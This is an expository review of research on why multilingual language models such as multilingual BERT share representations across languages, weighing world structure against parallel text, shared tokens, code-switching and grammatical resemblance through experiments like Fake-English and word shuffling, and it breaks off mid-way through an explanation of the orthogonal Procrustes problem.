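# Do multilingual language models share features because of the world or because of their training text? Parallel text, shared tokens and code-switching as rival explanations

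## The finding to be explained and the rival explanations

Multilingual BERT is a language model that Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released in 2018. They trained it on raw text from the 104 largest Wikipedias, without giving it a dictionary, a set of translations or labels for the language of each text. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) and *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) found that it could still transfer what it learned between languages. After being trained on a task with examples in one language, usually English, it could do the same task in others, less well but usually far better than by guessing.

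Much larger models also share representations across languages, and *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) documents this for grammatical concepts. According to *When Meanings Meet* (2026), researchers still know little about how this sharing emerges in training. Perhaps it emerges because the languages all describe the same world, and a model that predicts text well finds the same structure behind each of them. Or perhaps the training text links the languages through translations, names spelled alike and pages that mix languages, in which case the sharing mostly reflects the corpus.

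### What the model learns to do

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might split "unkindly" into "un", "kind" and "ly". Multilingual BERT has a single list of about 120,000 tokens for all its languages. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long row of numbers that training adjusts. Wu and Dredze give the example of "DNA", which is one entry in the list and so has the same embedding in an English article as in a Chinese one. Twelve layers then update each token's numbers using information from the tokens around it, so "bank" has a different representation next to "river" than next to "loan".

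BERT is a masked model, trained to restore hidden tokens from the context on both sides. In "Paris is the ___ of France", it can use "Paris" and "France" to recover "capital". An autoregressive model such as GPT must predict the next token from only "Paris is the". Neither task directly rewards a model for matching up languages, so a model could in principle represent Hindi and French separately and still do well at both tasks.

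Zero-shot transfer is the usual evidence that multilingual models share features across languages. Researchers fine-tune a trained model (train it a little further) on a task in one language, then test it in another language without giving it any examples of the task in that language. A common task is XNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing the guitar". Wu and Dredze fine-tuned multilingual BERT on the English version. It then scored 82.1% in English, 74.3% in Spanish, 69.3% in Chinese and 50.4% in Swahili. Guessing would score about 33%.

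A more direct approach is to measure alignment, the degree to which a sentence and its translation have similar representations inside the model. Pires and colleagues took 5,000 sentence pairs and averaged the token representations in each sentence. They then added the average shift from English to German to each English sentence and looked for the nearest German one. The nearest was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. They needed the shift because the two languages occupy different regions of the model's internal space, though the regions have similar layouts. Wu and Dredze also found that a simple classifier could identify the language of a text with about 96% accuracy from any layer they tested. So a model can share features between languages and still represent which language a text is in.

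### One world behind every language

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, set out the best-known version of the world-structure explanation in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He starts from the claim that most details of a physical system have no effect on anything far away. A gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle. In a box of gas, chaos erases all information about where individual molecules started, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain predictable.

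Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that most physical systems have short summaries containing whatever matters at a distance. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. The third, convergence, is that many kinds of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critical review of Wentworth's programme, separates the convergence claim from the particular mathematics Wentworth uses to describe the summaries. The multilingual evidence bears on convergence, not on the mathematics.

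The hypothesis bears on language. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth argued that people can learn what a word means from a few examples only because there are few candidate meanings. If that is right, speakers of English and Chinese have mostly attached different sounds to the same list of things. A model predicts text about rain, debt or tigers better if it represents the things themselves, and learning to do that from English gives it most of what it needs for Chinese.

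This is why agreement across languages looked like good evidence. The English and Chinese words for rain share no characters, so if a model represents them similarly, the similarity must come from something else, and rain itself is a natural candidate.

Shared features are weaker evidence for the role of the world when the texts in different languages were not produced independently. Let S be the observation that a model shares features across languages, and W the claim that structure in the world is enough to produce the sharing. S supports W to the extent that P(S | W), the probability of seeing S if W is true, exceeds P(S | not W), the probability of seeing it if W is false. P(S | not W) would be low if the texts came from two communities that never had any contact, but it rises if they include web pages that print every notice in both languages. If it gets close to 1, S is almost no evidence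 for or against W. W could still be true, but we would need other evidence for it.

Multilingual BERT is also a single network with one set of parameters, whereas the convergence claim concerns different learners. A network with limited capacity may reuse features across languages just to save space. Zhou and Salhan (2025) proposed the cleaner comparison of training a separate model on each language, with the same architecture and budget, and then checking whether the models' features correspond.

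Some people who expect convergence doubt that it goes as deep as Wentworth suggests. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, compares it to the evolution of sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which developed similar bodies from very different ancestors because they faced similar pressures. On this view, learners with similar training in similar environments will often agree, but they could stop agreeing if the architecture or the training changed. Shared features in one family of models would fit this weaker view as well as they fit Wentworth's.

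### Ties within the training text

Translations are the most obvious link between languages in the training text. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, give the example of an Airbnb page that describes a Toronto loft in French and then in English. When the model processes the English half, it can use the French, and it will predict "terrace" better if it has learned that "terrasse" means the same thing. It would do this through attention, the part of the network that lets one token draw on others in the same stretch of text. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, point to attention as the plausible mechanism but note that nobody had established whether it works that way in practice. Attention can connect a sentence to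 its translation only when the two appear together, so it cannot connect a Wikipedia article to a translation that the model processes separately.

Parallel text is scarce on the ordinary web. In the English, French, German and Spanish web text that Shao and colleagues examined, about 2% of the material mixed languages, and 14% of that was parallel, or roughly 0.3% of the whole. Much of the parallel text came from online dictionaries and from doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. Small amounts may still matter, since *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which relatively little parallel text improved cross-lingual ability. Developers of recent models often add translations on purpose, so parallel text could explain some of the features these models share across languages.

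An anchor is a token that appears in the text of both languages, such as a year, a web address, a surname or a loanword. Anchors can link two languages even if no document contains both. Because an anchor has one embedding, training in either language adjusts the same numbers. Pires and colleagues suggested how the effect might spread to other words. For example, the German and Russian words for war both often appear near "1945". Each needs a representation that works well next to that shared token, which pulls the two words closer together, and they then pull on the words that appear near them. Languages that share a script have many more anchors than languages that don't, although some are misleading, such as the German article "die", which is unrelated to the English word.

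Anchors can affect transfer in a second way, which occurs only during fine-tuning. Suppose a model learns from English examples that "Merkel" is a person's name. It can then mark "Merkel" as a name in a Spanish sentence without understanding any Spanish. Wu and Dredze describe this as supervision leaking directly into the target language. It would raise transfer scores without any deeper alignment between the languages, and it's easy to confuse with the gradual effect of anchors during the original training.

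Code-switching puts a word of one language where a word of another belongs. If a model reads "she bought some pan at the bakery", the surrounding English pushes its representation of Spanish "pan" towards that of "bread". In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how strong this effect can be by training small GPT-style models on about 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. For some of the models, they had a large language model rewrite two thirds of the corpus, switching individual words in one third and whole sentences in another. They then used each model's representations to pick a sentence's translation from 997 candidates by similarity. Between English and Chinese, the choice was correct 61.4% of the time for models trained on switched text first and ordinary text last, compared with 5.5% for models trained on the same documents unmixed, in the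 same order.

When Rooryck and colleagues inserted random foreign words instead of coherent code-switching, the alignment did not appear, so putting two languages side by side was not enough. This also suggests that the web's accidental mixtures, such as an English article about forest fires followed by a French notice about Flash Player, do not link languages strongly. The main reason for caution about the 61.4% is the amount of code-switching. Code-switched documents made up two thirds of the corpus here, compared with about 1.4% of the corpus that Shao and colleagues studied, where they were 72% of the mixed-language material. The experiment shows that a lot of coherent code-switching can align languages in a small model, but it leaves open how much effect the small amount in natural text has in a large one.

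Comparable text, which covers the same subjects in different languages without being translated, is the least visible of the four. Two Wikipedias, for example, can both have thousands of articles on rivers, footballers and villages, written to similar conventions, and in both the word for "river" appears near the words for "source", "flows" and "sea". A learner could match the two vocabularies using only these patterns of which words appear together. This is close to the world-structure explanation, since rivers do have sources and flow to the sea. But encyclopedia editors also choose similar subjects and treat them in similar ways, which can make two corpora more alike than the world alone would make them.

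### Resemblances between languages

A third possible explanation is that human languages resemble each other in structure. They have nouns and verbs, they put words in a limited range of orders, and a few words in each are very common while most are rare. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) groups such properties under the name structural similarity, meaning everything about a language that would stay the same if its script changed. A model could align two languages by their grammar even if the corpus had no parallel text, shared tokens or code-switching to link them. This alignment wouldn't be a discovery about the world outside language either, because facts about that world don't determine whether the verb comes before the object.

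Pires and colleagues found signs that similar word order helps transfer in part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. After fine-tuning on English, multilingual BERT labelled 87.1% of words correctly in Bulgarian, which usually has English word order, but only 49.4% in Japanese, which puts the verb last. Neither language uses the Latin alphabet, so shared spelling is unlikely to account for the gap. Across many languages, accuracy averaged 81.6% for transfer between subject-verb-object languages and 66.5% for transfer from those languages to verb-last ones.

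The pattern is lopsided, though, because models fine-tuned on a verb-last language did about as well on verb-middle languages (64.0%) as on other verb-last ones (64.2%). If matching word order fully explained the results, the second figure should be clearly higher. Most of the verb-middle languages in the sample are also European and related to one another, so the apparent effect of word order may be an effect of relatedness.

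What people choose to talk about is another possible explanation. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* remarked that the concept "tree" probably depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" also depends on human instincts and history. English and Chinese texts might therefore agree about justice because people wrote both. Another commenter objected to the strong form of the hypothesis on the grounds that languages and cultures often divide things up differently, and added that training a model on material people made strongly favors learning their concepts, whether or not those are natural.

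### What happens when a cause is taken away

The explanations make different predictions about what happens to alignment when an experimenter removes the supposed cause.

| Explanation | How to remove the supposed cause | Prediction if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Give the two languages texts about different things (nobody can remove the world itself) | Alignment falls. Cutting only the ties in the text leaves it mostly intact |
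| Parallel text | Take out documents that contain a text and its translation | Alignment falls, even if the languages still have tokens in common |
| Anchors | Give each language its own token numbers, even for words spelled the same | Alignment falls, most of all between languages with a common script |
| Code-switching | Take out documents that mix languages without translating | Alignment falls, even if translations remain |
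| Comparable text | Pair an encyclopedia in one language with, say, forum posts in the other | Alignment falls, although translations and tokens stay as they were |
| Resemblance between languages | Change the grammar of one language, for example by scrambling its word order | Alignment falls. Cutting only the ties in the text leaves it mostly intact |

World structure and linguistic resemblance are hard to tell apart because both predict that alignment survives the loss of translations, anchors and mixed documents. Separating them requires changing the grammar while keeping the subject matter fixed, or the reverse. World structure and comparable text are even harder to separate, because making texts less similar in subject also reduces how much of the world they both describe.

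More generally, removing a possible cause can show that it is unnecessary, but not that it has no effect in ordinary training, when all the possible causes are present. Translations and anchors could each be enough to align two languages, in which case removing either one would change little, even if both contribute when present.

Leino and Tiedemann, for example, trained English-Finnish models with and without added parallel text and found similar overall alignment at the end, so the translations were not necessary for that alignment. But the models trained with translations may have come to share representations sooner, and they had fewer neurons specific to one language. Adding a cause, as Rooryck and colleagues did with code-switching, can instead show that a given amount is sufficient, but not whether ordinary training text contains anything like that amount.

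The choice of measure matters too. When Shao and colleagues removed mixed-language documents, translation quality fell by more than half, while scores on understanding and reasoning tasks hardly changed. Either result alone would have suggested a simple but wrong answer about the effect of mixed text.

### Shared tokens as the first suspect

In 2019 the leading explanation was the anchor, a token that appears in more than one language. Pires and colleagues tested one version of this idea on name recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organisations in a text. Names suit the test because they often keep their spelling from one language to the next. Using a dataset in 16 languages, they fine-tuned a model on each language in turn and tested it on all the others.

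The overlap for each pair was the number of word pieces that appeared in names in both the training and the test data, divided by the number that appeared in names in either. If the training names and the test names each used 1,000 pieces and shared 200, the overlap would be 200 out of 1,800, or about 11%.

They ran this on multilingual BERT and on the original BERT, which had trained on English alone. The score, F1, counts both missed names and false alarms. The English-only model's transfer scores fell as the overlap shrank, reaching almost zero for languages in different scripts. Multilingual BERT's scores stayed roughly flat over a wide range of overlap, and were between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no pieces in common.

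The English-only model could learn to find names in Dutch and Spanish when it had examples in those languages. When Pires and colleagues fine-tuned and tested it within a single language, it scored 84.2% in Dutch and 81.8% in Spanish, close to an established system. Its failure to carry the skill over from another language, except where the names themselves looked the same, was therefore not simply due to an inability to process those languages.

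In the most striking case, multilingual BERT was fine-tuned to tag parts of speech in Urdu, which was written in Arabic script, and then correctly tagged 91.1% of words in Hindi, which uses Devanagari. None of its labelled training data was in Devanagari. Everyday Hindi and Urdu are so close that many linguists treat them as one language in two scripts, so this is an unusually easy pair. The result is good evidence that transfer does not need a common script, but weak evidence that it would work as well between less similar languages.

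Pires and colleagues measured the overlap between fine-tuning data and test data, so their experiment bears on whether memorised names leak from one language to another. It doesn't test whether anchors mattered in the original training on Wikipedia, where numbers and web addresses occur in practically every language, whatever the script. Pires and colleagues showed that multilingual BERT does much more than memorise vocabulary, and still proposed that pieces common to all the languages had drawn the rest together during that training.

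Wu and Dredze found evidence that looked more favourable to shared tokens. They compared transfer from English with the percentage of word pieces in the target language's test data that also appeared in the English training data. The correlation was above 0.5 in four of their five tasks. The exception was XNLI, arguably the task that depends most on meaning. They concluded that sharing word pieces helps transfer.

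But such a correlation is weak evidence of a cause. The languages that share the most word pieces with English tend to be its relatives and neighbours, such as Dutch and German. They also have similar grammar, and their speakers write about many of the same things. Any of these similarities could produce the correlation, whether or not shared word pieces contribute. Separating their effects required changing the training text, which K and colleagues did by rewriting English in an alphabet that no other language uses.

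## English rewritten in an alphabet no other language uses

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives every character a number, such as 97 for "a" and 98 for "b". K and colleagues created Fake-English by adding the same large constant to the number of every character in text from the English Wikipedia. Fake-English keeps the word order, word frequencies and subject matter of English, and subtracting the constant recovers the original text. But it shares no characters with any other Wikipedia, so it has no anchors. Even the year 1945 is a different string in Fake-English and in Russian, with a different token and embedding in each.

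BERT can't undo the disguise by subtracting the constant, because it never receives the character numbers. A separate program first splits the text into word pieces and replaces each piece with its position in a list, which is unrelated to Unicode. "Cat" might be entry 812 and its Fake-English version entry 40,377. The embeddings start out random, so at first the Fake-English version of "cat" is no closer to "cat" than to "Tuesday". If the two end up close together, it is because they occur in similar contexts.

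Fake-English may not split into tokens exactly as English does. Dufter and Schütze (2020) point out in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* that BERT's usual tokenizer has special rules for punctuation, so it can split "dry-cleaning" differently once the hyphen has an unfamiliar character code. If this has any effect, it should make transfer harder, because Fake-English would be slightly less like English.

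### What removing the overlap did

K and colleagues trained each BERT model on only two languages, so that no third language could link the two. One language was English or Fake-English, and the other was Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They used 1 GB of Wikipedia text per language, except for Hindi, for which they used the entire Hindi Wikipedia. The standard model had 12 layers and about 133 million parameters.

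They tested transfer on XNLI and on name recognition. For XNLI they fine-tuned the whole model on English or Fake-English examples and tested it in the other language. For name recognition they used news and social media text that native speakers had labelled, and trained a separate network to find the names from BERT's representations. This difference in training matters when they shuffle the text. The table gives accuracy for XNLI and F1 for names, averaged over five runs.

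| Tested in | XNLI, from English | XNLI, from Fake-English | Names, from English | Names, from Fake-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 |

On XNLI, Spanish lost the most. It shares the most word pieces with English, so this would be expected if anchors helped. But even Spanish kept about 96% of its margin over the 33% that guessing scores. K and colleagues give no spread for the XNLI scores, and differences of half a point could easily be noise. On names, the only statistically significant fall was in Russian, while Spanish and Hindi scores rose slightly.

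The Spanish name score is particularly informative because the shift also rules out memorised names. The Fake-English form of "Merkel" never appears in Spanish, yet the score did not fall.

The shift removed other links between the languages besides the anchors. Wikipedia articles often contain foreign words in their own script, such as the Cyrillic name of Moscow in an English article, and some print a poem beside its translation. K and colleagues shifted every character in the English text, so the Cyrillic there no longer matches anything in the Russian text. English words in Russian articles don't match anything in Fake-English either. No document can therefore connect Fake-English tokens to Russian ones, whether through a translation, code-switching or a name. Removing all these links together largely answers the worry that one might make up for the loss of another.

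The training procedure still connected the two languages in a few ways. Both used the same special markers, such as the one that takes the place of a hidden word, and BERT sometimes replaces a hidden word with a random token, which may come from the other language. Dufter and Schütze later found that these details contribute to alignment. K and colleagues tested the end-of-sentence marker by giving each language its own. XNLI accuracy rose by 1.3 points in Spanish, stayed the same in Hindi and fell by 0.4 in Russian, so transfer between the languages did not depend on sharing this particular marker.

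The result may also depend on the type of model, since *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) found that bilingual autoregressive models transferred less well when their two languages shared no tokens.

### Matching a copy and matching a language

K and colleagues also trained a model on English and Fake-English together. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, it scored 78.0% on XNLI in Fake-English and 77.5% in English, so transfer was almost perfect even though the two shared no ordinary tokens.

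This is less impressive than it looks. Let σ be the rule that replaces each English token with its Fake-English double. Then for any sentence w₁, …, wₙ,

P_Fake-English(σ(w₁), …, σ(wₙ)) = P_English(w₁, …, wₙ).

English and its copy in the new alphabet have the same probability distribution under different labels, so a perfect one-to-one match exists for the model to find. Relabelling can't turn English into Spanish, which has different words for a live fish and a fish on a plate and often omits pronouns that English requires. A model would probably also align two relabelled copies of a large file of chess games, and nobody would take that as evidence that it had learned about a world that both copies describe.

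The English and Fake-English corpora may even have contained the same sentences. The example in CogComp's *Preprocessing-scripts*, the instructions that the researchers' group published with the code, makes both files from one source text. If K and colleagues built the real corpora that way, every English sentence had an exact translation somewhere in the training data. Attention couldn't have connected a sentence to its translation unless they appeared together, but each English word would have occurred exactly as often as its Fake-English counterpart. That could matter a lot, because Dufter and Schütze found much weaker alignment between English and a disguised copy when the two came from different halves of a small corpus.

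The Spanish, Hindi and Russian results are therefore stronger evidence. Different people wrote those texts, mostly choosing their own details, and there is no perfect match with English for a model to find.

A model can transfer well between English and Spanish without representing a sentence and its translation interchangeably. K and colleagues made a version of XNLI in which the first sentence was in one language and the second in the other. The Fake-English and Spanish model scored 78.5% when both sentences were in Fake-English, 70.9% when both were in Spanish, and only 57.9% when the first was in Fake-English and the second in Spanish. The Fake-English and Hindi model scored 45.7% on the same kind of mixture.

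K and colleagues suggest that the model may classify sentence pairs partly by matching words in one sentence to words in the other. If so, it could apply the same procedure within Spanish as within English and still be bad at matching a Spanish word to an English one. This would fit what Pires and colleagues found earlier, that languages occupy different regions of multilingual BERT but have similar layouts. XNLI transfer is evidence that two languages share some structure inside the model, but it overstates how closely the model aligns their individual words.

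Deeper models transferred much better. When K and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters roughly constant, Russian accuracy rose from 45.0% with one layer to 67.6% with 24, and the gap between Fake-English and Russian fell from 21.6 points to 11.3.

### Shuffling the sentences

Transfer still worked after the shift, so some other similarity between the languages or their subject matter must support it. K and colleagues tested word order first. In each sentence, they swapped the two word pieces in 25%, 50% or 100% of all possible pairs (a ten-piece sentence has 45). They did this to both languages during the original training, but left the fine-tuning and test sentences in their normal order.

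In a second experiment, they kept Fake-English intact but removed almost everything except word frequency from the text in the other language. They replaced that text with random words, drawn so that each word was as common as before. If "de" made up 6% of the Spanish words, it would make up about 6% of the random ones. A model might match words across languages by how common they are, and this experiment tested whether that would be enough.

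| Text used in the original training | XNLI Spanish | XNLI Hindi | XNLI Russian | Names Spanish | Names Hindi | Names Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 70.9 | 59.6 | 65.7 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 54.2 |
| 25% of pairs swapped | 68.9 | 51.4 | 63.6 | 42.3 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 65.5 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 16.3 |
| 100% of pairs swapped | 62.5 | 43.1 | 53.6 | 39.4 | 2.9 | 16.3 |
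| Word frequencies only | 35.4 | 36.3 | 34.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

Full shuffling lowered XNLI accuracy by 8.4 points for Spanish, 12.1 for Russian and 16.5 for Hindi, but all three stayed well above chance. With only word frequencies preserved, accuracy was 34% to 36%, close to guessing.

Even the mildest shuffling was more severe than its percentage suggests. In a ten-piece sentence, 25% of the pairs means about 11 swaps, enough to move nearly every piece at least once. That may be why most of the drop in name recognition came at this first step, but it doesn't explain why XNLI scores kept falling steadily afterward.

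### Which words occur together

Unlike the random text, the shuffled text preserves information about which words appear in the same sentence. If "the doctor sent the patient to hospital" is shuffled, "doctor" is still in a sentence with "patient" and "hospital". Likewise, in the shuffled Spanish text, "médico" is still in sentences with "paciente" and "hospital". In the random text, "médico" is as likely to appear with the words for glacier and sonata as with "paciente" and "hospital".

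One can put this more exactly. Let P(u) be the probability that a sentence contains the word u, and P(u, v) the probability that it contains both u and v. The quantity

log [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Shuffling within sentences leaves it unchanged for every pair of words. Drawing words at random pushes it close to zero for all of them. If the English and Spanish tables of these values have similar patterns, a learner can work out that "doctor" belongs with "médico" without ever finding the two in one document.

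K and colleagues noted that their shuffled text still contained this information. In *mbert study*, a summary published with the code, K, Wang and colleagues guessed that the missing similarity might lie in n-grams, or sequences of adjacent words. But full shuffling breaks up most of these sequences, so they can't account for much of the transfer that survived it. The tendency of certain words to appear in the same sentence, in any order, is a better candidate.

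Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) provide some independent support for this in *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* They trained BERT models on Wikipedia in 15 languages, then repeated the training with the same text cut into 20-token segments. Cutting the text made the models much worse at matching words to their dictionary translations when there were a million sentences per language, but improved the matching for several languages when there were 200,000. The researchers concluded that BERT learns from distant words as well as nearby ones, but needs a lot of text to learn from the distant ones.

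The frequency experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. K and colleagues turned the whole second language into noise, and a model cannot learn what "médico" means from noise, even with help from English. The experiment shows that frequencies are not enough for transfer, but it does not show that the other missing information matters specifically for connecting languages, because a model also needs that information to learn Spanish at all.

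### Damage to the model itself

The shuffling experiment has the same problem. A model trained on scrambled sentences may be a worse model overall, and it then has to do its tasks on normal sentences, which are unlike those in its original training. Either effect could lower the Hindi score even if English and Hindi shared as many features as before. The shuffled models' scores in Fake-English would help check for this, but K and colleagues report their scores only for the other language.

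Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) provide a partial substitute in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They trained a masked model on English books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in every sentence, then fine-tuned it on tasks in normal English. On the tasks scored by accuracy, it averaged only 3.3 points below a model trained on normal text. On MNLI, the English dataset that XNLI extends, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 82.6%. A model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored 71.9%, and one with no training before fine-tuning scored 65.7%.

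If general damage from shuffling lowered the scores of K and colleagues' models by the same 3.5 points, weaker sharing would account for the remaining losses of about 5 points in Spanish, 9 in Russian and 13 in Hindi. These estimates are rough and probably too high. Sinha and colleagues used 16 GB of English text and found signs that their models relearned word order during fine-tuning. A model that K and colleagues fine-tuned on Fake-English could relearn only English order, which would help less in Hindi, where the verb usually comes last.

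The two groups also shuffled different units. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) points out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces. The pieces of a long word stayed together, so their models could learn some local order. K and colleagues swapped the pieces themselves, so "un", "kind" and "ly" could end up far apart in a sentence, which makes it harder to learn even what individual words mean.

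How much word order matters also depends on the test. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the reader can tell who did the explaining only from the word order. Ravishankar and colleagues found that Sinha and colleagues' shuffled model lost 8.1 points on average on a group of tasks that included sentences like this. The losses can be larger without fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues tested for the verb form that agreed with its subject, accuracy fell from 91% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

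This probably explains the collapse in name recognition. K and colleagues trained a separate network on top of BERT's representations for that task, so BERT couldn't relearn word order. Finding names also depends heavily on nearby words. The fall in Hindi from 62.9 to 2.9 therefore probably reflects a lot of damage to the model as well as lost sharing between the two languages' features, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much sharing was lost.

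### Order and grouping

A later experiment provides the missing English scores. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, Chai, Liang and Duan (2022) trained bilingual models with disjoint vocabularies and changed only the English, in both the original training data and the task data. When they completely shuffled the English word order, XNLI accuracy in English fell from about 84% to between 70% and 71%. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 39.8% in Spanish, from 73.9% to 35.1% in Russian and from 69.5% to 39.2% in Hindi. The models still worked moderately well in English, but very little carried over to the other languages. General damage to the models is unlikely, on its own, to explain why accuracy fell so much more in those languages than in English.

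Chai and colleagues then shuffled the sentences without breaking up their phrases. In their example, "Mandyakoppalu is a small village in India" becomes "is in India village a small Mandyakoppalu". This puts the words almost as far out of order as a full shuffle does, but "in India" stays together. Transfer barely declined. Spanish scored 76.4%, Russian 71.3% and Hindi 70.2%, which was slightly above Hindi's original score. Much of what K and colleagues attributed to word order may therefore depend on which words group together, since their shuffling destroyed both.

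When Chai and colleagues put English verbs after their objects and changed nothing else, XNLI scores in six other languages moved by less than a point. This weakens the earlier evidence that matching word order helps transfer, and supports the suspicion that relatedness between languages, not word order, produced the pattern that Pires and colleagues found. But word order can't be entirely irrelevant, since Dufter and Schütze found that fully reversing it in one language almost eliminated alignment in a small model.

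Chai and colleagues concluded that knowing which words occur together contributes little to transfer. This is hard to reconcile with the 62.5% that K and colleagues got in Spanish after shuffling everything. The most likely reason for the difference is that K and colleagues scrambled both languages, so their models could treat both as loose collections of words. Chai and colleagues' models had one scrambled language and one normal one, and methods that work for the scrambled language may be of little use for the normal one. Word co-occurrence does seem to be enough for partial sharing when the two languages come in the same form, though phrases add a good deal more.

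Phrases, like patterns of co-occurrence, partly reflect the world. "Small" groups with "village" because the village is small. Sinha and colleagues raise the possibility that understanding language depends less on sentence structure than on the structure of the world, much of which a learner can infer from patterns of co-occurrence. This could explain the sharing that remained after English was rewritten in the new alphabet.

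It could also come from the choice of texts, because K and colleagues trained all their models on Wikipedias, which are comparable text. The shift removed every word the English text shared with the others but did not change its subjects.

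## Two languages separated step by step, up to wholly separate models

K and colleagues removed the words that English shared with other languages, but each of their models still ran both languages through one network. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, also divided the network. They trained bilingual BERT models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese, reduced the parts the two languages shared at each step, and finished with separate single-language models that shared none.

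The ordinary model in their study had eight layers and one token list for both languages, and was trained on text from the two Wikipedias. They fine-tuned every version on English XNLI examples and tested it in the other language, where guessing would score about 33%.

| What the two languages share | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the ordinary bilingual model) | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
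| Everything except anchors | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| All eight layers, but not the embeddings or output layer | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| Embeddings, output layer and top five layers | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Embeddings, output layer and top two layers | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Top two layers only | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

To remove the anchors, Wu and colleagues attached a language label to every word, so "Paris" in the French text and "Paris" in the English text became different tokens. As with Fake-English, this also removed any link between the languages through foreign phrases quoted in an article. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average, about as little as in K and colleagues' experiment.

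The next step separated the embeddings and the output layer, which turns the final representation of a hidden token into a score for every entry in the token list. The French result barely changed, but the Chinese result fell to 60.8%. Wu and colleagues concluded that sharing an output layer helps to connect languages. That may be right, but they also separated the embeddings that mark each token's position and stopped BERT's random replacement words from coming from the other language. Any of these changes could have contributed.

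Separating the lower layers reduced transfer much more. With six of the eight layers separate, accuracy was 43.6% in Russian and 37.4% in Chinese, and the score for recognising Chinese names fell from 63.6 to 3.1. These models still had shared embeddings, and therefore anchors, but transfer to Chinese almost disappeared. When Wu and colleagues separated the embeddings too, accuracy in both languages was within three points of guessing.

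Part of this decline may be unrelated to sharing between languages. During fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues froze every layer that belonged to one language, so a model with six separate layers had only two left to train on the task. But the French model had the same restriction and lost only 12 points, compared with 31 for Chinese, so the restriction probably explains less than half of the Chinese loss.

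### Added translations and different text

Wu and colleagues also added anchors by using PanLex, a collection of bilingual dictionaries, to replace up to 15% of the words in each training batch with translations. An English sentence might then contain the Chinese word for "river". Chinese accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.1%, while Russian gained 1.1 points and French 0.4, so this artificial code-switching helped most where the languages had least in common. As in Rooryck and colleagues' experiment, though, the switches were far more common than in ordinary web text.

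In another variation, Wu and colleagues made the two languages' text less comparable by keeping the English Wikipedia but replacing the other language's with an equal amount of text from Common Crawl, a general archive of web pages. XNLI accuracy was 74.2% in French, 65.8% in Russian and 66.5% in Chinese, an average loss of 1.4 points. Name recognition fell by 6.2 points on average, but the French and Russian test data for that task came from Wikipedia, which put models trained on other text at a disadvantage. In Chinese, where the test data came from elsewhere, the loss was only 1.7 points.

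So the training text doesn't have to come from an encyclopedia in both languages. But this is a fairly weak test of whether the texts have to cover similar subjects, because a large sample of the web also covers cities, illnesses and football. A harder test would pair Wikipedia in one language with much narrower text in the other, such as court judgments.

### Separate models and a rotation

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model learns similarly shaped representations of its two languages and overlaps them to save its limited capacity. If so, the representations should have similar shapes even when different networks learn the languages. To check, they trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese.

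The numbers inside two such models can't be compared directly because each model starts from its own random values. Suppose, with two numbers per word instead of hundreds, that an English model puts "rain" at (1, 0) and "sun" at (0, 1), while a French model puts "pluie" at (0, 1) and "soleil" at (−1, 0). The positions differ, but a quarter turn takes each English word to its French translation. The turn has to be tested on a word that wasn't used to find it. If "snow" is at (0.9, 0.2), the turn takes it to (−0.2, 0.9), and "neige" should be near that point.

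Mathematicians call the search for the best turn the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let each column of X be the English representation of a word or sentence, and let the same column of Y be the other model's representation of its translation. The aim is to find the rotation W, possibly including a reflection, that minimises the total squared distance between the rotated English points and their translations:

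‖WX − Y‖² = ‖WX‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WXYᵀ).

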